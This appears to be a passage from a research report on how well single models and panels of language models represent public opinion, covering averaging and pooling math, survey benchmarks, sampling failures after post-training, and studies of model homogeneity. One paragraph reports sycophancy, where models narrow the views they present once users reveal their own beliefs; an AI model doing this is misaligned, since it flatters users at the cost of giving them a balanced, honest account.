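We need to compare the share choosing each answer to see how well a panel of models matches a population. Suppose the public splits 60/30/10 on marijuana, with 60% supporting full legalisation and 10% supporting prohibition. One model gives 70/15/15 and another gives 70/25/5, so their average is 70/20/10. One model overstates support for prohibition by five points and the other understates it by five, so these errors cancel in the average. Both models overstate support for full legalisation by ten points, and so does the average.

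Averaging can also be worse than using the better model alone. If we measure error by squaring the difference on each option and adding up the squares, the two models have errors of 0.035 and 0.015, and their average has an error of 0.020. This measure guarantees only that the error of an equally weighted average is no larger than the mean of its members' errors.

Over many questions, a panel's error has a part that cancels and parts that do not. Li and colleagues derive a decomposition that we can write as

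$$\mathcal{E} = \|\bar\mu\|^2 + \bar c + \frac{\bar v-\bar c}{k}.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the panel's mean squared error over the questions. The vector $\bar\mu$ is the panel's constant lean, its average deviation from the population across all questions. The number $\bar v$ is the average variance of a single model's deviations across questions, and $\bar c$ is the average covariance between two models' deviations.

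If the models all overstate support for whichever option comes first on the list, that is a constant lean and belongs to the first term. If they all overstate support for legal marijuana but understate support for the death penalty, the errors may cancel across questions and leave no constant lean. However, the models still err in the same direction on each question, which raises $\bar c$. These two terms make up the shared displacement from the population, which averaging cannot remove. Only the last term shrinks as models are added, provided the new models resemble the old ones.

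There is a simpler formula for models with equal squared errors. Let $c$ be the mean alignment between their deviations, including any constant lean. The alignment of two models is 1 if they deviate from the population in exactly the same way, 0 if their deviations are unrelated and negative if they tend to deviate in opposite directions. The panel's error as a fraction of one model's error is then

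$$\frac{1+(k-1)c}{k}.$$

With $c = 0.3$, three models leave 0.533 of one model's squared error and nine leave (1 + 8 × 0.3)/9 = 0.378. Infinitely many would leave 0.3, so nine models achieve almost 90% of the possible improvement. The typical distance from the population is the square root of the squared error, so it falls by less, to about 61% of one model's distance with nine models and 55% with infinitely many.

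This is the effective-votes formula upside down, but the correlation here measures whether models depart from the population in the same direction, while the effective-votes correlation measures whether they miss the same supposedly correct answers. The error of a random sample of people has no such floor. If the public splits 60/30/10 and we ask $m$ people at random, the expected squared error is $0.54/m$, which falls towards zero as we ask more people.

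The formula also implies that a model can be worth adding even if it is inaccurate alone. If the rest of the panel understates a minority's views, a community model that overstates them by the same amount will offset the panel's deviation.

### Voting, averaging and multiplying

A system can still lose the benefits of a varied panel when it combines the models' answers into one. Suppose people split 60/30/10 among options A, B and C, and three models answer A, A and B. If the system reports the share of models choosing each option, it gives 67/33/0, at a total variation distance of 0.1 from the population. If it reports only the majority answer, it gives 100/0/0, at a distance of 0.4. Neither output includes C. Three models with one answer each must give C either no share or at least a third, and the smallest distance they can achieve is 0.1.

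When the models supply probabilities instead of single answers, the system can average them or multiply them. Averaging is also known as *linear pooling*. Multiplying the probabilities for each option and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1 is a form of *logarithmic pooling*. The three rules can favour different options even when the models' answers are exactly the same:

| | A | B | C |
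|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Model 2 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Vote for each model's likeliest answer | 1 vote | 1 vote | no votes |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Multiply and rescale | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

Voting eliminates C, averaging keeps it at 25%, and multiplying makes it the winner, although it was neither model's first choice. The products are 0.035 each for A and B and 0.0625 for C, which comes out highest because neither model gives it a very low probability. A gentler version of logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean, here the square root of each product. Rescaled to sum to 1, these give 0.30 each for A and B and 0.40 for C, so C still wins.

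If the models are experts looking for a fact, the geometric mean can be the right way to combine their probabilities. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed and finds nothing, another looks under the second and finds nothing, and each divides almost all the remaining probability equally between the other two beds. Together, their searches nearly prove that the monster is under the third bed. The average of their probabilities for that bed is only about 50%, while the geometric mean gives it about 95%.

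Opinions and evidence combine differently. In another example from the same work, two experts know nothing about a coin's bias, and each sees it land heads once. Each then gives a probability of 2/3 that the next flip will be heads. If they saw the same flip, the combined probability should stay at 2/3, but if they saw different flips, it should rise to 3/4. But if two-thirds of the people in each of two communities support a policy, then two-thirds of the combined population supports it, regardless of how either group formed its opinion. If Models 1 and 2 in the table accurately represent two communities of equal size, their average exactly matches the combined population. Their product is a distance of 0.22 from it, because it nearly doubles the support for C.

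There may still be a reason to choose C if the two communities have to live under one policy. An option that a quarter of each community prefers may be easier to accept than one that 95% of one community would not choose. But C would then be a compromise, and the system should not present it as a measure of public opinion.

Multiplication also gives every model a veto. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that if any model with a positive weight gives an outcome zero probability, the logarithmic pool does too, whereas in a linear pool the other models can still give it a positive probability. A veto could protect a minority from an answer it finds intolerable, but it would also let one community's model rule out another community's answer. If three community models each always give a different answer, multiplication gives every option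 a probability of zero, and the results can't be rescaled to sum to one.

Near-certainty has almost the same effect. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and another gives them 0.3 and 0.7, averaging produces about 0.65 and 0.35, while multiplying and rescaling to sum to 1 produces about 0.98 and 0.02. Post-training often concentrates a model's probability on one answer, so multiplying lets the model with the narrowest range of answers dominate the result.

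### Why more diversity can make the match worse

It may seem that developers should just choose models whose deviations from the population are as varied as possible. Li and colleagues prove that this can backfire. They measure diversity with the *participation ratio*, which estimates how many independent patterns the models' deviations contain. It ranges from 1, if all the models deviate in the same way, to $k$, if no two models' deviations are related. The panel's error, on the other hand, is

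$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{\Omega}{k^2}\sum_j \lambda_j b_j, \qquad \sum_j b_j = 1.$$

In this identity, $\Omega$ is the sum of the individual models' squared errors, $\lambda_j$ is the strength of pattern $j$ among their deviations, and $b_j$ measures how much of that pattern remains after averaging. The participation ratio, $k^2/\sum_j\lambda_j^2$, depends only on the strengths, not on how wrong the models are or whether their deviations add up or cancel.

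Li and colleagues construct an example in which the population splits 50/50 on every question and each panel has four equally inaccurate models. In the first panel, the models form two unrelated pairs, and the models within each pair always agree. In the second, any two models have an alignment of ½. The second panel is more diverse (a participation ratio of 2.29 versus 2) but has a higher squared error (0.3125 versus 0.25).

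The ratio depends on the mean square of the six pairwise alignments, and the error depends on their mean. In the panel of pairs, two alignments are 1 and four are 0, so both quantities are 1/3. In the other panel, all six are 1/2, so the mean square is lower (1/4) but the mean is higher (1/2). That panel avoids strong agreement between any two models, but all four tend to deviate together, and averaging preserves that shared deviation.

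Squaring also removes the difference between agreement and opposition. If one member of each pair in the first panel reversed all its answers, the participation ratio would stay at 2. But the panel would split 50/50 on every question, as the population does, so its error would fall to zero.

These cases were deliberately constructed. When Li and colleagues tested real models, panels they selected for both diversity and accuracy matched people better than panels of the most accurate models. Diversity can therefore be a useful guide, but a developer with survey data can directly measure how far a panel's answers are from the population's.

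### Who decides how much each community counts

In forecasting, the weights in a weighted average usually reflect how reliable or well-informed each expert is, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* explains them this way. But how well a model represents a community is a separate question from how much that community should count. A small community's model may be unreliable because little text by its members exists, and giving the model less weight for that reason would also reduce their influence and could silence them.

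Weighting communities by population is one of several defensible ways to combine their answers. In the January 2026 survey, 3% of liberal Democrats and 19% of conservative Republicans wanted marijuana to be illegal. If two communities held these views and the first were nine times as large as the second, weighting them by population would give prohibition 4.6% of the combined answers, and weighting them equally would give it 11%. Weighting each community by the square root of its population would give 7%. Lionel Penrose's work on voting power suggests this third method for assemblies whose members represent countries of different sizes. Population weights treat individuals equally, equal weights treat communities equally, and square-root weights fall in between.

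The calculation also starts from a given list of communities. A young conservative farmer could belong to three of them, and the system might count her three times or not at all, depending on how its developers define each community. The developers might also give more weight to people whom a policy affects most, such as patients who use marijuana as medicine. Political philosophers have a related dispute about whether more competent citizens should have more say. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Estlund objects that nobody can establish competence beyond reasonable doubt, so people who are excluded could rightly complain about being ruled by others. A community whose model receives little or no weight could make a similar complaint.

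Developers could use an algorithm to find the weights that best match a survey, but somebody would still have to choose whom to survey. Surveys of American adults, of the product's users and of people in every country where the product is available would each produce different weights.

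## Survey comparisons of one model with human populations

Researchers can use existing opinion polls to test whether a model represents a population. They give the model a poll's questions and answer options, measure how its answers are distributed across the options, and compare that distribution with the respondents' answers. Pollsters also record details such as age, party and religion, so researchers can compare the model with particular groups as well as with the whole public.

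### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a test called OpinionQA from 15 of Pew's polls of Americans. It pairs 1,498 questions with the distribution of answers from the whole sample and from each of 60 demographic groups. They tested nine models, all now obsolete. The four base models were OpenAI's ada and davinci, and j1-grande and j1-jumbo from AI21 Labs. The five post-trained models were text-ada-001, text-davinci-001, -002 and -003, and j1-grande-v2-beta.

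Survey options often have an order, such as from "a great deal" to "not at all", which total variation distance ignores. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the *Wasserstein distance* (WD), the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other when moving an answer two options along costs twice as much as moving it one. For a question with $N$ options, the score is

$$1 - \frac{WD}{N-1},$$

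which is 1 for a perfect match. On marijuana, suppose the public splits 60/30/10 and a model always answers "legal for both uses". To match the public, 30% of its answers must move one step and 10% must move two, so the distance is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 and the score is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. A model that splits its answers evenly among the three options also scores 0.75. A score that sounds respectable may therefore reflect no information about the public at all.

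All nine models were further from the American public than even the least typical of the 60 groups. Most matched the public about as poorly as Democrats match Republicans on climate change. The base models were closest to moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants and Catholics, while OpenAI's post-trained models leaned towards liberal, educated and wealthy respondents. The post-trained models still matched liberals no better than the base models did. The post-trained text-davinci-003 was further than the base model davinci from both liberals and conservatives, but especially from conservatives. It scored 0.721 against liberals and 0.661 against very conservative respondents, compared with 0.774 and 0.772 for davinci.

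The main reason is that text-davinci-003 typically gave one option a probability above 99%. It was almost certain to select approval of Joe Biden, which made its answers a caricature of Democrats, who disagree among themselves. Prompting the models to answer as members of a group usually helped a little but removed none of the disparities between groups, even though the researchers counted, for each question, whichever of three prompts came closest to the group's real answers.

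All nine models poorly represented some of the same groups, including widowed people, Mormons and people aged 65 or over, so using one model to fill another's gaps may not work.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, a long-running study of people's beliefs around the world. They tested one post-trained Anthropic model and measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. The model was most similar to respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

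Even there, the match could be poor. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, but 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. Prompting the model to answer as someone from a particular country brought its answers closer to that country's on average, but sometimes replaced one distortion with another. By default, the model gave a probability of 0.8% to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. When prompted to answer as a Russian, it gave 73.9%, though only about 31% of Russians held that view. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of speakers of those languages.

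### Three ways to read a model's distribution

Both studies used *token probabilities*, which are how likely the model is to produce each possible next token, or fragment of text. The researchers recorded how likely the model was to continue the prompt with "A", "B" or another option letter. This takes only one call to the model per question, but some companies do not disclose the probabilities, and changing the order of the options can change the result.

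With *repeated sampling*, researchers ask the question many times, or once for each of many personas, and count the answers. This is closest to what a crowd of users would see. If the model replies with just a letter, the share of each answer should approach its token probability as the number of samples grows, provided that the model's *temperature*, a setting that makes its answers more varied when raised, is 1. The results can differ if the model answers in its own words or writes out its reasoning first.

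Asking for a *stated distribution*, the model's own estimate of how a population would answer, also takes just one call per question.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, showed how much this choice matters. They asked five models to match how particular groups answered questions about American politics and society, international issues and which books they would like to read. Each model wrote one string of 30 answers, such as "ABBBA…", in proportions meant to match the group's, instead of being sampled repeatedly. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real groups' answers, where lower is better. Splitting the answers evenly among the options, which requires no knowledge of the groups, gave a distance of 0.363.

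| Model | Token probabilities | String of 30 answers | Stated distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Claude Opus | not reported | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Claude Haiku | not reported | 0.309 | 0.254 |

GPT-4 did far worse than an even split when judged by its token probabilities, but was practically tied for the best of the five when judged by the distribution it stated. Raising the temperature to flatten its token probabilities reduced its distance from 0.550 to 0.273, which suggests that its main problem was overconfidence. The same correction barely helped Llama 3, whose distance fell only from 0.495 to 0.469.

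Some of the error in the 30-answer strings is unavoidable because the sample is so small. Even 30 answers drawn at random from the real distribution would be at an average distance of 0.115 from it.

### Describing a distribution but not sampling from it

A model may fail to answer in the right proportions even when the prompt states them. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports experiments from July 2026 in which GPT-4o was told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When the percentages were swapped, it answered B every time. GPT-4o evidently used the instruction to pick the likelier answer, but not to vary its answers.

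Raising the sampling temperature could not produce a 70/30 split between the two answers. The log-probabilities of answers A and B differed by 14.75, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B. Sampling at temperature $T$ divides this difference by $T$, and a 70/30 split needs a difference of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The temperature would therefore have to be about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2.

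The researchers tried eight prompts that asked GPT-4o for one answer per call, including some that warned it about the problem or took it through a sampling procedure step by step. The prompts' average distances across five target distributions ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. When the researchers asked for a list of 20 answers or for percentages instead, the average distance was 0.03. But the lists were not really random samples, because GPT-4o put the answers in almost the same order each time. When the researchers asked for a list of one answer, the original failure returned. The 30-answer strings that Meister and colleagues collected may likewise show that a model can compose a list with roughly the right proportions, without showing that separate users would receive answers in those proportions.

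To find out where the problem arises, the researchers turned to small open models. Again the prompt contained the target percentages, so these distances measure the ability to sample and not knowledge of public opinion. Base models missed the targets by about 0.2 on average. The post-trained versions missed by 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.45 for Mistral-7B and 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. For OLMo-2 7B, the average distance grew at every stage:

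| Stage of OLMo-2 7B | Distance from the stated targets |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After direct preference optimisation | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.442 |

Each stage builds on the one before, so the figures do not isolate the damage a later stage would do by itself. More training is not always harmful, however, since Qwen2.5-Coder, which received further pretraining but no instruction training, had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than its base model's 0.203.

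These comparisons may be flawed because the base models saw three worked examples in their prompts and the post-trained models saw none. The researchers therefore also kept the prompt fixed and added varying amounts of the parameter change from post-training. For Qwen2.5, the distance was 0.198 with none of the change, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. This is good evidence that post-training itself contributes to the problem.

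The same gap appears with real opinions. On 100 five-option questions from OpinionQA, the researchers compared answers from 100 personas, one answer each, with a single stated distribution for the American public. The distances from Pew's results were:

| Model | Sampled with personas | Stated distribution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.436 | 0.293 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.525 | 0.241 |
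| Qwen3-8B | 0.465 | 0.240 |

Better-chosen personas, based on the demographic details of people who had answered each question, did not help; the distance was 0.484. Even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's stated distributions were least accurate, sampling did worse, with a distance of 0.494 compared with 0.339 for the stated distributions. Varying the wording and the order of the options between calls, however, reduced the overall distance for sampling from 0.46 to 0.36.

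The researchers also gave invented target percentages to five other models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B. Single answers missed the target by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 tests, while lists never missed by more than 0.05. GPT-5.4's single answers were less rigid than GPT-4o's, missing a 70/30 target by only 0.13. GPT-4o was an old model by July 2026, and the survey comparison did not include the newer models, so it is unclear how closely their sampled opinions would match the public's.

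### Base models give better samples, post-trained models better estimates

If post-training makes answers less varied, researchers who want simulated respondents might do better with base models. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues tested this in *Emulate or Estimate?* (August 2026) with three pairs of base and post-trained models. They used 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew survey, for Americans in general and for six groups, including Democrats, Protestants and people with high incomes.

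They simulated interviews in which the models replied in their own words without seeing the answer options. Another language model then assigned each reply to an option. This avoids any bias towards a particular letter, but the classifier made mistakes of its own: its agreement with a human expert was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also asked every model for stated distributions. The average total variation distances were:

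| Model | Sampled, base | Sampled, post-trained | Stated, base | Stated, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B (3.1 after post-training) | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were clearly better at producing samples, and post-training improved the estimates of the two larger models. But by this measure the base models' samples were hardly better than an even split, which uses no information and had a distance of 0.271. By Wasserstein distance, the base models beat an even split in 20 of 21 comparisons, which means their errors tended to fall on options near the right ones.

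The base models also better reproduced which groups differ most from one another. They shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. A panel of post-trained personas could therefore make a population look much more polarised than it is.

Grief-Albert and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 only for stated distributions, and it had the lowest distance of all, 0.142. Anthropic has not released the base model, so nobody outside the company can check whether it would give more lifelike answers. The survey was several years older than the models' most recent training text, so some apparent errors may reflect real changes in opinion.

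### A good estimate of answers the model would not give

The distribution a model states can match a population well and still predict the model's own answers poorly. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to answer World Values Survey questions as people from particular countries would. For 37% of the questions on average, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest token probability. On those questions, a model that always gives its most likely answer would never give the one it described as most common.

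The stated distributions scored between 0.843 and 0.875 on the same scale as OpinionQA, and the token probabilities scored between 0.765 and 0.804. The two methods were about equally good at identifying a country's most popular answer, but the stated distributions scored higher because they were more spread out, as human opinions usually are.

When OLMo was not told to represent a particular country, its stated distributions matched only one of 66 countries and regions better than they matched Mongolia, although its training text included almost no Mongolian. This is probably because Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, so a roughly even guess was close to the truth. Anyone reporting high representativeness should therefore also report the score of an even split, as Meister and colleagues and Grief-Albert and colleagues do.

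Liu and colleagues proposed a weighted average of the two distributions and tested it on those three models and on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Across other survey questions, the average agreed with the model's most likely answer 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the stated distribution. The average was somewhat further from human opinion than the stated distribution was, at a distance of 0.338 compared with 0.288. It gives researchers a more accurate summary of the model but does not change the answers users receive.

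### Matching the answers but not the people

Every comparison so far covers one question at a time. Suppose half of a population supports legal marijuana and opposes the death penalty, while the other half holds the opposite view on both. A simulated population in which half the people support both and half oppose both would match the 50/50 split on each question, but none of its members would have the same pair of opinions as any real person.

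Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this problem in October 2026. For each real respondent, they found the simulated respondent with the most similar answers to 100 questions and recorded the distance between the two. They took the 95th percentile of these distances, which only 5% of people exceed, so that the measure would reflect people whom the simulation covers badly. Finally, they divided it by the same figure for real respondents' nearest real neighbours:

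$$\text{respondent coverage gap} = \frac{d^{95}_{H\to G}}{d^{95}_{H\to H}}.$$

Here $H$ is the set of human respondents and $G$ is the set of generated respondents. A fresh sample of real people scores about 1, and higher scores mean worse coverage.

The study tested how well GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 12B, gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.3 70B simulated American respondents to the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies, a survey about voting and politics. For combinations of characteristics such as "female, in her thirties", each model generated 100 respondents. The prompts included up to three of a simulated person's earlier answers, so that later answers could be consistent with them.

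| Source of simulated respondents | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Independent draws from the human percentages | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Statistical model that also uses correlations between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

All six models did worse than a procedure that draws each answer independently, without trying to create a coherent person. The comparison slightly favours the statistical methods, which used the answers of the people they had to match. Kumagae and Kaneko therefore adjusted the models' answers to fit the human percentages on each question. The gaps narrowed to 1.13–1.15 and 1.18–1.23, which were smaller than for independent draws but still larger than for the method that used correlations.

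Gemma, Gemini and Llama produced too many people with typical combinations of opinions and too few with unusual ones. On the election survey, the other three models often produced combinations unlike those of any real respondent. Generating more people narrowed the gap only slowly. On a subset of the World Values Survey groups, the gap fell to 1.003 with 10,000 independent draws per group, but stayed between 1.09 and 1.13 for the three open models tested at that size.

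Showing a model all of a simulated person's earlier answers reduced the gap in every case, and the stronger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as independent draws on the election survey. But no language model in any of these tests beat the statistical method that used correlations. This matters most to researchers who want to study how opinions go together or to simulate conversations between people, and it may not matter to someone who only needs the percentage in favour of legalisation.

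### Covering views in open-ended answers

People who talk to a chatbot rarely ask it to choose A, B or C, and the quality of an open-ended answer depends on which views it includes. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) created PluralEval to measure this, and presented it in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July. PluralEval splits people's responses to a subjective question into claims that do not overlap, then checks how many of them a model's answer covers. In a discussion of marijuana, for example, "a ban mostly helps criminals" and "legal sales would raise tax revenue" would count as two claims, even though both support legalisation.

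Using WildSCOPE, their dataset of real online discussions, Mundada and colleagues found that models covered fewer views when users revealed their own beliefs. This is a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model that gives a balanced answer to a neutral survey question may give a narrower one to somebody who has just argued for one side. Surveys that never mention the user's opinion would not detect this.

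PluralEval measures Overton pluralism, so it does not show whether a model gives each claim the weight it has among the public. The people who join a discussion may also differ from those who stay silent. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a test can only measure coverage of the viewpoints its collection method captures.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, instead recruited 1,208 people to represent the US population and used their judgements to score the coverage of eight models' answers to 60 questions. The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1, and DeepSeek V3 had the highest. This suggests that assistants leave out a good deal even when they have room to present several sides.

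The results also depend on how finely researchers divide up opinions. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), a comparison of human and generated book reviews, Gemini 2.5 with personas covered 98.0% of the topics that human reviewers raised, and GPT-4 covered at most 62.7%. But all the models tested, including Llama-3.1-8B, covered considerably fewer of the reviewers' perspectives on those topics. Generated reviews can mention a book's ending, for instance, without reflecting the range of opinions about it.

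### What it means to say that one model cannot represent people

The claim may mean that the model cannot estimate people's opinions accurately. This is the weakest version of the claim for well-surveyed American groups, since Claude Opus 4.6's estimates were about half as far from the truth as an even split. It is more plausible for populations that pollsters rarely reach, where there may be no data to check the estimates against. Averaging several models' estimates would help to the extent that their errors are in different directions.

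It may instead mean that the model does not *express* the range of opinions it can describe. The evidence for this is much stronger, at least for the post-trained models tested. But this does not show that several models are necessary. For a multiple-choice question, a simple program could prompt one model for the distribution of answers, then pick answers at random in those proportions. Open-ended answers are harder because somebody must also decide which views to include.

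Finally, it may mean that the model does not *reproduce individuals*. Picking answers at random from stated percentages would not solve this, even if the percentages were perfect. The independent draws in Kumagae and Kaneko's experiment worked this way and still left gaps of 1.16 and 1.25. Using several models could make this worse if a router sent each question to a different one, because a simulated person's answers might then contradict one another. Community models might do better if one model answered all questions for each simulated person, but they would still have to capture differences between people within a community.

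## Measurements of how much models differ from one another

A group of models can represent more people than a single model only if its members differ in the right ways. If two models always argue for full legalisation of marijuana, one in a chatty style and the other in a formal style, their answers look different, but neither represents the 40% of Americans who want something else. On factual questions, models that make the same mistakes provide few effective votes, however many models there are.

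Researchers have mostly measured whether models write similar text and whether they make the same mistakes. Fewer have measured whether models leave out the same people's opinions, probably because that also requires data about people.

### Similar answers to open-ended questions

The best-known evidence that different models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. Their main experiments used 100 of these, including requests for a metaphor about time and a motto for a self-help page. They tested more than 70 models and described 25 in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1.

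To compare the answers, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts with vectors $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means that they are unrelated.

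Jiang and colleagues compared a model's 50 answers to the same request with one another and found an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Randomly paired answers to different requests, used as a baseline, had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2.

Some models from different companies also used the same phrases. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose answers had an average similarity of 0.81, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a product description. Two Qwen models gave exactly the same self-help motto, which is less surprising because they come from the same developer.

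The 25 models gave 1,250 answers to each request. On average, the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models. The researchers warn that a group of models may not be truly diverse if its members share training data and methods. They suggest that developers may use overlapping data or train on text that other models wrote, but they could not test this because the companies keep the details private.

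### A stricter comparison

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these findings in September in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, starting with the most famous example. Jiang and colleagues had reported, based on a plot that reduced each vector to two dimensions, that the metaphors about time formed just two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

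Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for metaphors about time and 11 other topics. A two-dimensional plot of the answers captured only 25–41% of their variation. They also obtained answers from 43 of the original models and applied three clustering methods to the metaphors about time. These produced from 4 to 44 clusters, which suggests that the number depends heavily on the method.

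They therefore had another model, Claude Fable 5, read each answer and record what it compared time to, which could be several things. The river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the original ones. The weaver appeared in only 13.6% of the new answers, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket, and weaving appeared in 3.3% of the original ones. The models thus had one dominant idea and many rare ones. This corrects the description, but the models still hardly look diverse. Many of the rare comparisons came from five models that often offered several metaphors to choose from, and among answers that settled on one metaphor, 85.1% chose the river. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics.

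The more important objection concerns the baseline. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than, say, a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified different ideas in two ways:

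| How they identified different ideas | Median similarity | Pairs above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A clustering algorithm, 50 requests | 0.72 | 32% |
| Claude Fable 5's labels, 15 requests | 0.70 | 20% |

A similarity of 0.8 is therefore much less remarkable than it seems against the original baseline. Some effect remains, though. Jiang and colleagues found that 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for the pairs with different ideas.

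But the 61.2% figure comes from comparing each model's answers with its own other answers, so it is evidence that individual models repeat themselves but only weak evidence of how similar different models are. Average similarity between different models was as low as 0.71, about the same as the median for answers with different ideas. The least similar models may therefore have differed in substance quite often, although this comparison is rough because the two studies used different sets of models and requests.

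The finding that the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows what number to expect from 25 writers who think independently. The answers would all come from one model if each model's answers were most similar to its own other answers, and from about 22 models if it made no difference which model wrote an answer.

A comparison with people would help most. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so a model that does so 80% of the time might be reproducing a common human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers online but did not use them, because they suspected that language models had written most of them. They therefore leave open whether the "hivemind" is real. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' responses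 to other creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that nobody has checked, at this scale, whether embedding similarity matches human judgements of how alike two answers are.

They disagree with the original conclusion that developers need to change how they train models, because a different prompt also made the answers more varied. They measured variety with *effective rank*, which estimates the number of independent directions in which the answers' vectors vary. In the most successful prompt, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery:

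| Prompt | One model's answers | All 15 models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Write a metaphor about…" | 17.4 | 43.7 |
| The same request, addressed to a poet | 28.9 | 120.2 |

Using several models and changing the prompt each increased variety, and doing both increased it most. But some of the gain from using several models comes from having more answers, because the combined set has 750 answers per topic while each model's set has only 50, which can vary in at most 49 directions. The poet prompt raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be chance. Much of the added variety may therefore be in wording, which would not help people whose opinions are missing.

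### Making the same mistakes

Factual questions avoid the problem of deciding when two answers express the same idea. Kim and colleagues used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's Helm. They compared models in pairs and looked only at questions both got wrong, since two accurate models will often agree just because both are right.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
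|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

The chance rate is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while Helm's have four. Nearly every pair of models exceeded the chance rate. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, so a buyer who chose models from two companies for a second opinion could get practically the same model twice.

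More accurate models were more alike in their mistakes. The researchers' regression predicts that two Helm models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same wrong answer 60.2% of the time. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction rises to 73.7%. Coming from the same company adds only 2.2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy adds 5 points, less than sharing a company (6.6 points) or a base architecture (7.6 points). The link with accuracy held in both datasets, which weakens the case for products such as Model Council that combine several leading models.

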